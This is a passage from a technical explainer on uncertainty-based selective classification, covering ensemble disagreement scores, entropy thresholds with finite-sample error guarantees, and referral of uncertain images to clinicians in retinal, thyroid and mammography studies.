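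The case for using disagreement is stronger when the aim is to detect images unlike the training data. An ambiguous but familiar image can have high total uncertainty, whereas the networks may give confident but conflicting answers for an unfamiliar one. Turkoglu and colleagues tested this by mixing CIFAR-10 images into the CIFAR-100 test set. AUROC here is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-100 image.

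| Ensemble | Score | AUROC | Average on CIFAR-10 divided by average on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Total entropy | 0.819 | 2.8 |
| Deep | Mutual information | 0.825 | 3.2 |
| Singular value | Total entropy | 0.839 | 3.0 |
| Singular value | Mutual information | 0.827 | 3.4 |

The results of Turkoglu and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that mutual information is the more informative score for unfamiliar images. Mutual information did slightly better for the deep ensemble but worse for the singular value ensemble, and these figures come from a single run. Average mutual information did rise more sharply on the unfamiliar images, but a ratio of averages doesn't measure how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

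*Not Just How Much, But Where* gives clearer evidence for using disagreement. A network trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten Japanese characters, and mutual information had an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.665 for top probability. The comparison again omitted total entropy. The RETINA benchmark, discussed in the section on images that differ from the training data, tests such methods on a medical task.

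For ordinary errors, total uncertainty or the top average probability is a better default than disagreement. Some medical studies still rank images by disagreement, including *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. An operator considering disagreement should check how many ambiguous images the system would answer.

### Objections to the split

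Many researchers treat the two parts as separate kinds of uncertainty. They take the members' mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains however many training images there are. They take mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) accepts the formula but disputes this interpretation.

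One objection to mutual information is that it measures disagreement between members rather than ignorance. Suppose nothing is known about the probability of one of two classes, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.19, and the mean entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the members give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, even though this case reflects less ignorance because it rules out every value in between.

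Mutual information also depends on where in the probability range the members disagree. Two members that give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that give 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.075, although the gap is the same. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a fault. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, see it as reasonable, because further data would improve a model more when its members disagree about a nearly certain outcome. The dispute is about what a measure of ignorance should do, so experiments can't resolve it.

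The mean entropy has a different problem. It is computed from the same imperfect members, so it also reflects what they haven't learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the mean entropy started high and fell as the training set grew. The images were no less ambiguous in the larger sets, so a true measure of ambiguity should have stayed level. If two members both give 0.5, the image may be ambiguous, or neither member may have learned to tell the classes apart.

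How the members are generated also affects the split. In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. Both parts increased for a deep ensemble. For a Laplace approximation, which draws members from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network's weights, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. Across the experiments, total entropy was fairly sensible even when the split looked implausible, which is another reason to rank by the total.

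Later work found that the two parts often rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that both come from the same logits, which limits how differently they can behave. On ImageNet, it also found rank correlations of up to 0.45 between several methods' epistemic estimates and the true ambiguity of the images. Some correlation is therefore unavoidable, though the estimated parts sometimes correlated much more strongly with each other.

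How the networks are trained may explain part of this. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports an experiment that replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% increase in mean entropy. When only the last part of a pretrained network learned from the noisy labels, it changed by between 0.7% and 1.8%. Adapting a pretrained network, which is common practice, may therefore make the split less informative.

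The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same images, so their disagreement can't measure how the predictions would change with a different training set. Jain and Bates estimated this missing part of the uncertainty by giving the training examples random weights, training a separate ensemble on each reweighted set, and comparing the variation in predictions between sets with the variation between random starts.

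| Data | Variation from the choice of data, relative to variation from random starts |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 |
| News articles | 0.42 |

Random starts contributed more in every case, which helps explain why deep ensembles work well despite the omission. But the omitted part was largest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images, and an operator might particularly want to know it when working with a small medical dataset.

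Gillis and Trappenberg call the distinction a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. A system that sees only one blurred photograph can't resolve the ambiguity, but a second view could provide the missing information. The split can still suggest why a prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't establish the cause.

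### Disagreement about particular classes

A single number also doesn't show which classes the members disagree about. A dispute between two harmless conditions matters less than one between a harmless condition and a dangerous one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore divides mutual information between the classes:

Cₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average probability of class k and σₖ² is its variance across members. The formula comes from a quadratic approximation to the entropy near the average prediction. The curvature of the entropy in the direction of class k is −1/μₖ, so the same variance gives a larger Cₖ when the class is less probable. The sum of the Cₖ is close to the mutual information if the members' predictions stay near their average. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, each Cₖ is 0.16, so the sum is 0.32, while the exact mutual information is 0.37.

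*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) had earlier treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question and used the variance of that class's probability. This variance can't exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), so it is always small for rare classes. If a class's probability typically varies by 0.05 around its average, the variance is 0.0025 whether that average is 0.5 or 0.05. Cₖ is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.025 in the second, so it gives ten times as much weight to variation in the rarer class.

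Mutual information can also be divided exactly between classes, but each class's share then goes to zero as the class becomes less probable. The approximation avoids this but is least reliable for rare classes. In a test on 7,948 retina photographs, ranking images by the sum of the Cₖ gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by mutual information. But by the paper's own check, Cₖ was reliable for over 94% of images in the milder grades and only 63% in the most severe.

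That test used four grades of diabetic retinopathy and treated the two most severe as critical, since patients with them need treatment. The classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights. It made 30 predictions per image, each with weights drawn from that distribution. The miss rate in the table is the share of answered critical images that the system put in one of the two milder grades.

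| Score used to withhold images | Average miss rate over all coverages | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Total entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Variance, summed over the critical grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Largest Cₖ among the critical grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

Mutual information clearly beat total entropy here, whereas top probability won on CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible because the evaluation measure here counts only missed critical cases. Focusing on the critical grades helped further, but even with the best score, the networks missed 30% of the critical images they answered at 80% coverage.

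The best score depended on the method of producing the predictions. Another score from the same paper detects shifts in probability between the mild and critical grades from one prediction to the next. For the Bayesian network, its average miss rate was 0.416, worse than that of the largest Cₖ. Its miss rate was much lower than that of the largest Cₖ with Monte Carlo dropout (0.197 compared with 0.419), and also lower with a five-member deep ensemble (0.223 compared with 0.390). The paper attributes the dropout result to a worse approximation for the rare grades. That can't be the whole explanation, because the approximation remained good for the deep ensemble.

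None of the ten scores compared was an expected loss with a higher penalty for missing a critical case, although computing one requires only the average probabilities. Without such a score, the experiment can't show whether disagreement about critical grades adds anything beyond giving their probability more weight.

### Better ranking or just better accuracy?

Averaging several networks usually makes the classifier more accurate, which lowers its selective risk even if the ranking is no better. Cattelan and Silva argue that this explains part of the success of deep ensembles. Their Monte Carlo dropout results suggest that ranking can also improve. Accuracy was nearly the same as a single network's, but the system removed errors more effectively, especially with the larger of their two network designs.

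Rabanser and Papernot also found an improvement in ranking. Of the four methods they compared on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five networks reduced E-AURC the most. E-AURC depends partly on accuracy, but their loss predictor also added little to the ensemble, even on StanfordCars. These results support a real gain in ranking, though they don't separate the size of that gain from the gain in accuracy.

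Monte Carlo dropout doesn't always help. When Turkoglu and colleagues adapted pretrained vision transformers to four image datasets, the dropout version was less accurate than a single network on all four.

| Images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 86.3% | 76.6% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
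| Textures | 60.2% | 53.1% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| Pets | 81.4% | 25.9% | 89.2% | 90.1% |

The pets result comes from only about 200 training steps, so it is weak evidence about fully trained networks. The singular value ensemble's lead also comes partly from how its members are adapted. A single network adapted by changing its singular values already reached 91.8% on flowers and 78.4% on textures, so the adaptation method accounts for most of the gain on textures.

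A fair test of an ensemble should also include a larger single network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that such a network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to changed data. On unfamiliar data, differences between members did little to improve the uncertainty estimates, and the ensemble's improvement closely tracked that of a larger single network. An operator who wants only a better ranking may therefore not need several networks, although a single prediction can't provide mutual information.

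### Computing cost

A deep ensemble needs training, storage and computation per image in proportion to its size, so five members need five times as much of each as one network. Thuy and Benoit cite earlier experiments in which five members already gave a large improvement and adding members beyond ten helped little. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but ten predictions still take ten passes through it.

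Some ensembles need less training time, prediction time or storage than a deep ensemble. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at several points during its training, so it takes no more computation to train than a single network, but every copy must still process each new image. A batch ensemble shares most weights between members and gives each a small set of its own multipliers. Thuy and Benoit found that it matched a deep ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on synthetic images of industrial parts, while needing considerably less training time, prediction time and storage. In Turkoglu and colleagues' short pets experiment, the batch ensemble did badly, with an accuracy of 70.5%, so its advantage may depend on having enough training.

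Singular value ensembles mainly save storage. With eight members on a text-classification task, the method added 1% to the parameters of a single network, while a deep ensemble added 700%. Each input still took 175 billion operations, the same as for eight separate networks, and 21.9 milliseconds instead of about 25. An operator with a continuous stream of images therefore still has to compute every member's prediction for each image.

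## Setting the entropy threshold

After choosing a network and a score, an operator must set the threshold, which is the highest entropy at which the system answers. The right threshold depends on whether the operator wants to fix the share of images sent to people, cap the error rate among accepted images, or minimize total cost.

### Three targets

Suppose an operator has 2,000 labelled images that the developers didn't use for training or tuning. The table shows the results at five entropy limits, with a penalty of 1 for each referred image and 20 for each wrong answer.

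| Entropy limit | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1,240 |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 28 | 2.0% | 1,160 |
| 0.45 | 1,600 | 44 | 2.75% | 1,280 |
| 0.80 | 1,800 | 90 | 5.0% | 2,000 |
| None | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% | 3,200 |

If the staff can review 10% of images, the threshold is 0.80, because 1,800 of the 2,000 entropies are at or below it. This calculation needs no labels. With a sample of this size, the share of new images sent for review will usually fall between 8.7% and 11.3%.

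An entropy limit of 0.45 is unsafe if the operator wants at most 3% of accepted answers to be wrong, even though the observed error rates support it.

Total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.20. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 accepts another 400 images, of which 16 are misclassified. This adds 320 in error costs and saves 400 in referral costs. The next 200 images also include 16 errors, so accepting them would add 320 and save only 200. Accepting more images lowers the total cost as long as fewer than one in twenty of the additional images is misclassified. That ratio is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error.

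With these prices, Chow's rule would accept an image when its top probability is at least 0.95, if the probabilities are right. Entropy has no equivalent cut-off when there are more than two classes, because images with the same entropy can have different chances of error. The operator therefore has to use labelled images to find the entropy limit with the lowest cost. If prices change, the operator only needs to move the limit. Franc and colleagues contrast this with older methods that have to retrain the classifier for each new price.

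The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) requires the penalty for a referral to lie between the penalties for a correct answer and an error. If a referral were penalized more than an error, always answering would give a lower total penalty. The referral penalty should also account for mistakes by the people who review the images. These penalties can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and prefer to set a maximum error rate instead.

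### Why the observed error rate is not a guarantee

A low error rate on held-out images can be partly luck. If the true error rate among accepted images is 1%, a sample of 100 of them will contain no errors 37% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only at 299 images, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. An operator who sees no errors therefore needs 299 accepted images to claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, give the general formula for a maximum error rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ:

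n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − α))

At 95% confidence, showing that the error rate is at most 5% requires 59 images with no errors, and showing that it is at most 0.1% requires 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler bound that also works for losses other than right or wrong, but it would require about 15,000 error-free images to show an error rate of at most 1%.

When the sample does contain errors, the operator looks for the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. With x errors among n accepted images, this is the value b that solves

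Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing x errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. This b is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. For 12 errors in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.9%, compared with the observed 1.2%.

Searching for the best threshold makes the problem worse, because some thresholds will look good by chance. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) notes that searching L thresholds can raise the chance of failure from δ to as much as Lδ. The increase is usually smaller, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases.

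Zhou and Wang measured how often operators would exceed their error limit if they chose a threshold from observed errors alone. In simulations with 200 labelled cases, they chose the loosest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. On new cases, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With real scores from a detector of AI-generated images, the same rule exceeded its limit in 34% to 52% of random splits. The rule fails this often because it allows the observed error rate to reach the limit, with no margin for chance variation.

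A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. With five thresholds and an overall δ of 5%, each threshold must pass at 1%.

| Entropy limit | Observed error rate | Upper limit, one threshold tested | Upper limit, corrected for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.45 | 2.75% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| None | 8.0% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

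An entropy threshold of 0.45 now fails the 3% target, and 0.20 also fails after the correction. Only 0.05 passes, so the system classifies half the images instead of 80%.

The operator could instead choose a threshold on one set of images and test only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which is about checking mathematical answers, proves that both approaches are valid. Splitting the images avoids the correction but leaves fewer images for the test.

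### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

Trying every possible threshold on 2,000 images would require dividing δ by 2,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, tries far fewer:

1. Sort the m labelled images by confidence.
2. Set the threshold in the middle of the list and count the errors among the images above it.
3. Compute the upper limit from the equation above, with δ divided by k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
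4. If the upper limit is below the target, lower the confidence threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it to accept fewer.
5. Repeat in the middle of the remaining range, for k steps in all, and return the last threshold with its upper limit.

With 2,000 images, the search takes 11 steps, so each test uses a δ of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. The last threshold may have failed its test, so the operator should check the returned limit before using it.

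The proof also wrongly treats the thresholds as independent of the labels, although the result of each test determines the next threshold. This does no harm if the true error rate always falls as the threshold gets stricter, because then only k thresholds, all on one path through the search, could lead to a false acceptance. But the error rate can rise instead, as it does for EfficientNet-V2-XL at low coverage. In such cases more than k thresholds could cause a false acceptance, and dividing δ by k may not be enough.

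The algorithm produced the early ImageNet guarantee of at most 2% top-five error at almost 60% coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold on about 25,000 images and tested it on another 25,000, where a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 1.9%. For top-one error, the same 2% target reduced the ResNet-50's coverage to 26%. The networks are now old, but papers such as *When should we trust the annotation?* still use the algorithm.

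### Scanning from the strictest threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a method that tests many thresholds without dividing δ at all. The operator fixes a list of thresholds in advance, starts at the strictest and computes the upper limit for each in turn, always with the full δ. The scan stops at the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds the target, and the operator uses the one before it. Written for entropy, with U(h) as the upper limit for the images with entropy at or below h, the chosen limit is

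ĥ = the largest h on the list such that U(h′) ≤ α for every h′ ≤ h on the list

In the example, the thresholds 0.05 and 0.20 pass, with upper limits on the error rate of 1.9% and 2.7%. The scan stops at 0.45, where the upper limit is 3.5%. The operator can claim an error rate of at most 3% while answering 70% of the images, compared with 50% under the five-way correction.

The scan remains valid because only one test can cause a false claim. Some listed thresholds may have a true error rate above the target. Because the scan stops at the first failure, it can't accept any of these without accepting the strictest of them. The true error rates and the order of the list determine which threshold that is, regardless of the labelled sample, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most δ. The error rate doesn't have to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter, but the operator must fix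 the order before seeing the errors and must not continue past a failure to look for a better result.

The scan can't start at a very strict threshold, which would accept too few images to pass the test. With 20 accepted images and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still 14%. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the scan would have to start at a threshold that accepts at least 299 images. An operator can choose this threshold using other images, which don't need labels.

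A few confident errors can also stop the scan at the start, even if looser thresholds would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide δ equally among them. With four starting points and an overall δ of 5%, each starting point gets a δ of 1.25%, however many thresholds the scan tests.

### Using entropy in either method

Both papers used top probability in their experiments, but the guarantees require only a rule that decides from the image whether to accept it, and labelled images that weren't used to make the rule. The operator can therefore replace "top probability at least λ" with "entropy at most h". Geifman and El-Yaniv define confidence as a non-negative number, so log K − H(p), which gives the same ranking as negative entropy, fits their notation. A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it lowers the share of images the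 system can accept.

An operator who tunes a temperature or chooses between entropy and top probability needs to make those decisions on separate images or correct for every combination tried. *ShiftGuard* took the second approach on CIFAR-10, dividing δ = 0.05 by the 315 combinations it compared (five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three sizes of labelled set). The thresholds came from a separate set of 1,000 images.

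For a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, of which the system misclassified 15. The observed error rate was 1.8%, with an upper limit of 4.0% after correction and 2.7% without it. On 10,000 test images, the system answered 84.82% and got 2.05% of those answers wrong. Using top probability instead of entropy gave almost the same result, with 84.80% answered and 2.06% of those answers wrong.

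With fewer labels, the system had to withhold more images. Using the entropy threshold, it answered 80.6% of test images with 500 labelled images and 70.8% with 250. In the smallest set, a threshold had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images (68%) without an error to pass the corrected test. A score based on distances between image features did not meet the 5% target with either 250 or 500 labelled images. The three sets overlapped and all results came from one trained network, so the exact coverages would vary in a repeat.

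The observed error rate was 2%, below the 5% target, because 315 combinations were tested together. An operator who chooses one score and a short list of thresholds beforehand would lose less coverage.

### What the guarantee covers

A successful test supports a claim about the average error rate over all accepted images from the same source as the labelled ones. The 95% means that if many operators each drew their own labelled set and followed the procedure, at most 5% would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target.

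Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies a weaker guarantee, in which the error rate meets the target on average over possible labelled sets. Some sets can therefore give thresholds with error rates above the target. He compared the two guarantees on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. Choosing the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled images gave an average accuracy just under 90%, and a small correction brought it just above. The scan from *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples. The average guarantee allows more answers, but an operator has only one labelled set and can't tell whether its threshold gives an error rate above the target.

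Neither guarantee applies to any particular batch. If the true error rate is 2%, a batch of 100 accepted images has about a 5% chance of containing five or more errors.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any individual image. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A system may accept the prediction that the patient won't develop it, which is probably right, but a doctor who knew about the 30% risk might choose a different treatment plan. The paper proposes abstaining when the predicted probability is unreliable, which is a different aim from reducing the number of errors.

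Averages can hide large differences between groups too. Zhou and Wang set a single threshold for images from seven AI generators, with a 20% limit on the error rate. Among accepted images, the error rate was at most 2% for two generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. An operator who wants a guarantee for each class has to test each class separately. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in each of ten classes, the operator needs at least 299 accepted images per class, even if none is wrong and the operator doesn't correct for testing ten times.

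*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that methods like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee the error rate but not the share of images accepted or the overall benefit. A system can meet its error target and still refer more images than the staff can handle. The guarantee also no longer applies if the source of the images changes.

### Fixed cut-off or fixed percentile

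The operator can keep the entropy threshold fixed or refer a fixed percentage of each batch. A fixed threshold means the system treats identical images the same way every day, but the number of referrals varies. Referring a fixed percentage makes the workload predictable, but whether the system accepts an image then depends on the other images in its batch.

Suppose a clinic receives 100 images a day and refers those with entropy above 0.20, usually about 30, to reviewers. One day the camera lens is dirty and 60 images exceed the limit. The fixed limit refers all 60, while a rule that always refers the most uncertain 30% accepts half of them. The classifier mislabeled 15.5% of held-out images with entropies between 0.20 and 0.80, so the clinic could expect about five additional errors under the percentage rule. The error rate among accepted images would be almost 8%, above the operator's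 maximum of 3%. On an easy day with only ten images above 0.20, the percentage rule would send reviewers 20 images that the fixed limit would accept.

The tests described above support a fixed threshold. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves separate guarantees for a threshold set once from labelled data and for one recomputed with each new image, so the guarantee for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. A clinic with limited staff can keep the fixed threshold and let referred images wait on busy days. Referring a fixed percentage of images suits work where errors do little harm and reviewers' time is the main constraint, such as sorting a large archive.

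If images change gradually, the operator can also reset the entropy threshold using recent labelled images. For a related problem, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using only the latest K examples or giving each example 1% less weight than the one after it. A short window adapts faster but contains fewer images, so the upper limits on the error rate are higher and the system can answer less often. The 1% rule gives about as much information as 200 equally weighted images, which is too few to support a 1% error rate even if the system classifies all of them correctly.

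### Watching the referral rate

With a fixed threshold, a change in the referral rate can warn of a problem without any labels. If a system usually refers 30% of 500 images a week, most weeks will have between about 130 and 170 referrals by chance. The operator should investigate a week with 200, which might be caused by a new camera, a different mix of patients or a fault in preparing the images. If the system instead refers a fixed percentage of images, the referral rate never changes, so the operator should watch the entropy at the cut-off.

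A change in the referral rate doesn't show how the error rate has changed. The referral rate may rise because more difficult images have arrived and the system is correctly withholding them, or fall because a new scanner is making the network confident about wrong answers. It can also stay at 30% while errors increase, if the network is as confident about the new mistakes as it was about its earlier correct answers. Fisch and colleagues make the general point that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

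Detecting such errors requires checking accepted images. Reviewers can label a random sample each month without seeing the network's answers. If 6 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, the observed error rate is still 2%, but the 95% upper limit is 3.9%, so the sample is too small to confirm again that the system meets the 3% target. It is large enough to reveal a serious problem. For example, if 18 of the 300 are wrong, the 95% lower limit is 3.9%, which is good evidence that the system no longer meets its target.

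## Handing the uncertain images to people

The entropy threshold controls the error rate among the images the classifier labels, and the guarantees in the previous section cover only those images. People still have to label the rest, so an operator who wants to know the final number of wrong labels has to measure the classifier and its reviewers together.

### Accuracy of the combined system

Let c be the coverage, a the classifier's accuracy on the images it answers, and h the reviewers' accuracy on the images it refers. Then

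combined accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the classifier answers 80% of images with 97% accuracy and a human reader labels the other 20% with 85% accuracy. The combined accuracy is 0.776 + 0.170 = 94.6%, or 54 errors per 1,000 images. If the same reader averages 95% on all images, having them label everything would reduce the errors to 50 per 1,000, but they would have to look at five times as many images.

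An operator who assumed that the reader's 95% average also applied to the referred images would get 96.6% and wrongly conclude that the combined system beats the reader. A reader who averages 95% overall and 85% on the referred images must be right on 97.5% of the others, where the classifier manages 97%. The combined system loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percentage points by replacing the reader there. More generally, if people read the referred images as well as they would have anyway, two comparisons matter:

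- The combined system beats full human reading only if the classifier is more accurate than people on the images it answers.
- It beats the classifier alone only if people are more accurate than the classifier on the images it refers.

Both comparisons require measuring human accuracy separately on the images the classifier keeps and the images it refers to people. An overall average can be badly misleading, because images that are hard for a network are often hard for people too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether an animal was present, and animals may be camouflaged, far away or partly outside the frame. An ensemble of networks was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the roughly 1% it referred.

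Individual volunteers had labelled such photographs with 96.1% accuracy. When 198 people recruited online looked at referred images with no information from the networks, they were right only 58.4% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop, because the two groups differ and the experiment deliberately used equal numbers of images that the networks got right and wrong. But the participants clearly struggled with the same images as the networks, labelling 66.3% correctly where the networks were right and 50.5%, no better than guessing, where the networks were wrong. The networks were right on 57.7% of all referred images. Weighting the participants' results to match gives them an accuracy of about 60%, so sending the images to them would have prevented very few errors.

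A reviewer who has more information than the image can do better. A radiologist may have the patient's history or be able to order another scan, and a taxonomist may have the specimen. The operator should measure h under the conditions reviewers will work in, with the same information and time, and against labels that don't come from those reviewers. With 200 referred images and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the system refers 20% of images, that adds only about one point of uncertainty to the combined accuracy.

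### Simulated referral in retinal imaging

Many medical studies skip this measurement. They remove the most uncertain images, report performance on the rest and assume that doctors will handle the removed ones. In retinal imaging, this simulated referral goes back to *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017).

Researchers trained networks to classify retinal photographs as showing diabetic retinopathy or not, and tested them on 53,576 photographs from a public competition and 1,200 from the French Messidor collection. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the disease probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout, rather than by entropy. On the competition images, accuracy for detecting any retinopathy was about 87% when the network classified every image, and at least 90% on the remaining images when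 it referred the most uncertain 20% to people. Referring a random 20% left accuracy unchanged.

The table gives the AUC among the retained photographs.

| Test images | Disease to detect | None referred | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
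| Messidor | More than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

In several of these settings, referring at most 20% of images was enough to meet the British screening programme's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The RETINA benchmark, covered in the next section, later used the same kind of test.

If the network's accuracy is 87% on all images and 90% on the retained 80%, the combined-accuracy formula gives about 75% on the referred 20%. Doctors would improve on the network only if they were right on more than about 75% of those referred photographs. The simulation doesn't test this, because nobody read the photographs.

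Leibig and colleagues also report that referring images based on the ordinary softmax output gave no consistent improvement. This is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems, because they measured improvement by AUC on the retained images, which can fall even when a score removes errors efficiently.

### Thyroid ultrasound

A July 2026 study, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, goes further by simulating a complete clinical decision. Its system suggests whether a thyroid nodule needs a fine-needle biopsy, in which a doctor draws out cells to check for cancer. For each image, the system works as follows:

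1. Five networks each estimate the probability of malignancy, and the system calibrates and averages their estimates.
2. It refers the image to a radiologist if the networks' mutual information is above a limit.
3. Otherwise, it suggests no biopsy if the average probability is low and a biopsy if it is high. It refers the images in between.

The researchers chose the limits using a set of images reserved for that purpose. They aimed for 80% of images to pass the disagreement test, for at least 98% of the nodules in the no-biopsy group to be benign, and for at least 95% of those in the biopsy group to be malignant. Then they froze the system and applied it to 614 images from a different collection. They had originally planned an outside test with a stricter disagreement limit that only 50% of the development images would pass.

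| | Development collection, held-out images | Outside collection, same setting | Outside collection, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy suggested | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| Malignant among suggested biopsies | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

The study's abstract reports referral rates of 31.1% and 83.7%, but these come from different settings. At the same setting, the referral rate roughly doubled. Referring more images was appropriate, since the ensemble's accuracy at an ordinary cut-off of 0.5 fell from 89% to 67%, but the remaining suggestions still became less reliable. Malignant nodules were rarer in the outside collection (38% compared with 71%), which would lower the figure in the last row to about 83% even if the system had handled each type of nodule as before. The rest of the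 fall to 62.4% comes from worse performance.

On the development collection, the system suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules. It made only 443 such suggestions in total, so about 3% of them were wrong, and it narrowly missed its 98% target.

Entropy would probably have been a better score than mutual information. With two classes, ranking by the entropy of the average prediction gives the same order as ranking by top probability, which had an AURC of 0.031, compared with 0.045 for mutual information. With top probability as the score, the full procedure referred about as many images (32.3%) but suggested no biopsy for 0.14% of malignant nodules instead of 0.39%. The researchers kept mutual information as their main score because they set out to study disagreement between networks.

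No radiologist read the referred images in this study either, and the study doesn't count them as correctly diagnosed, so its results describe c and a but not h.

### Mammograms

Breast screening offers better evidence because screening archives contain the radiologists' decisions on every exam. In August 2025, Verboom and colleagues published a study of Dutch mammograms in *Radiology*, summarised in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. The data covered more than 41,000 exams of about 15,500 women from 2003 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each exam, and follow-up records identified the cancers they had missed.

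Verboom and colleagues used a network that finds suspicious regions in a mammogram and estimates the probability that each is malignant. They compared eight uncertainty measures, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and others on the probability itself. The best was predictive entropy, calculated from the mean probability of malignancy of the most suspicious region. If the entropy was above a limit, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise, the network's output alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. The researchers set the limits on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

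| Reading method | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 exams | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Hybrid | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |

The difference in detection is about two cancers among nearly 140, which is compatible with no loss or a somewhat larger loss. Only one cancer found at screening would have been missed because the network was confident and wrong. The first radiologist had also judged that patient, a 52-year-old woman, to be healthy.

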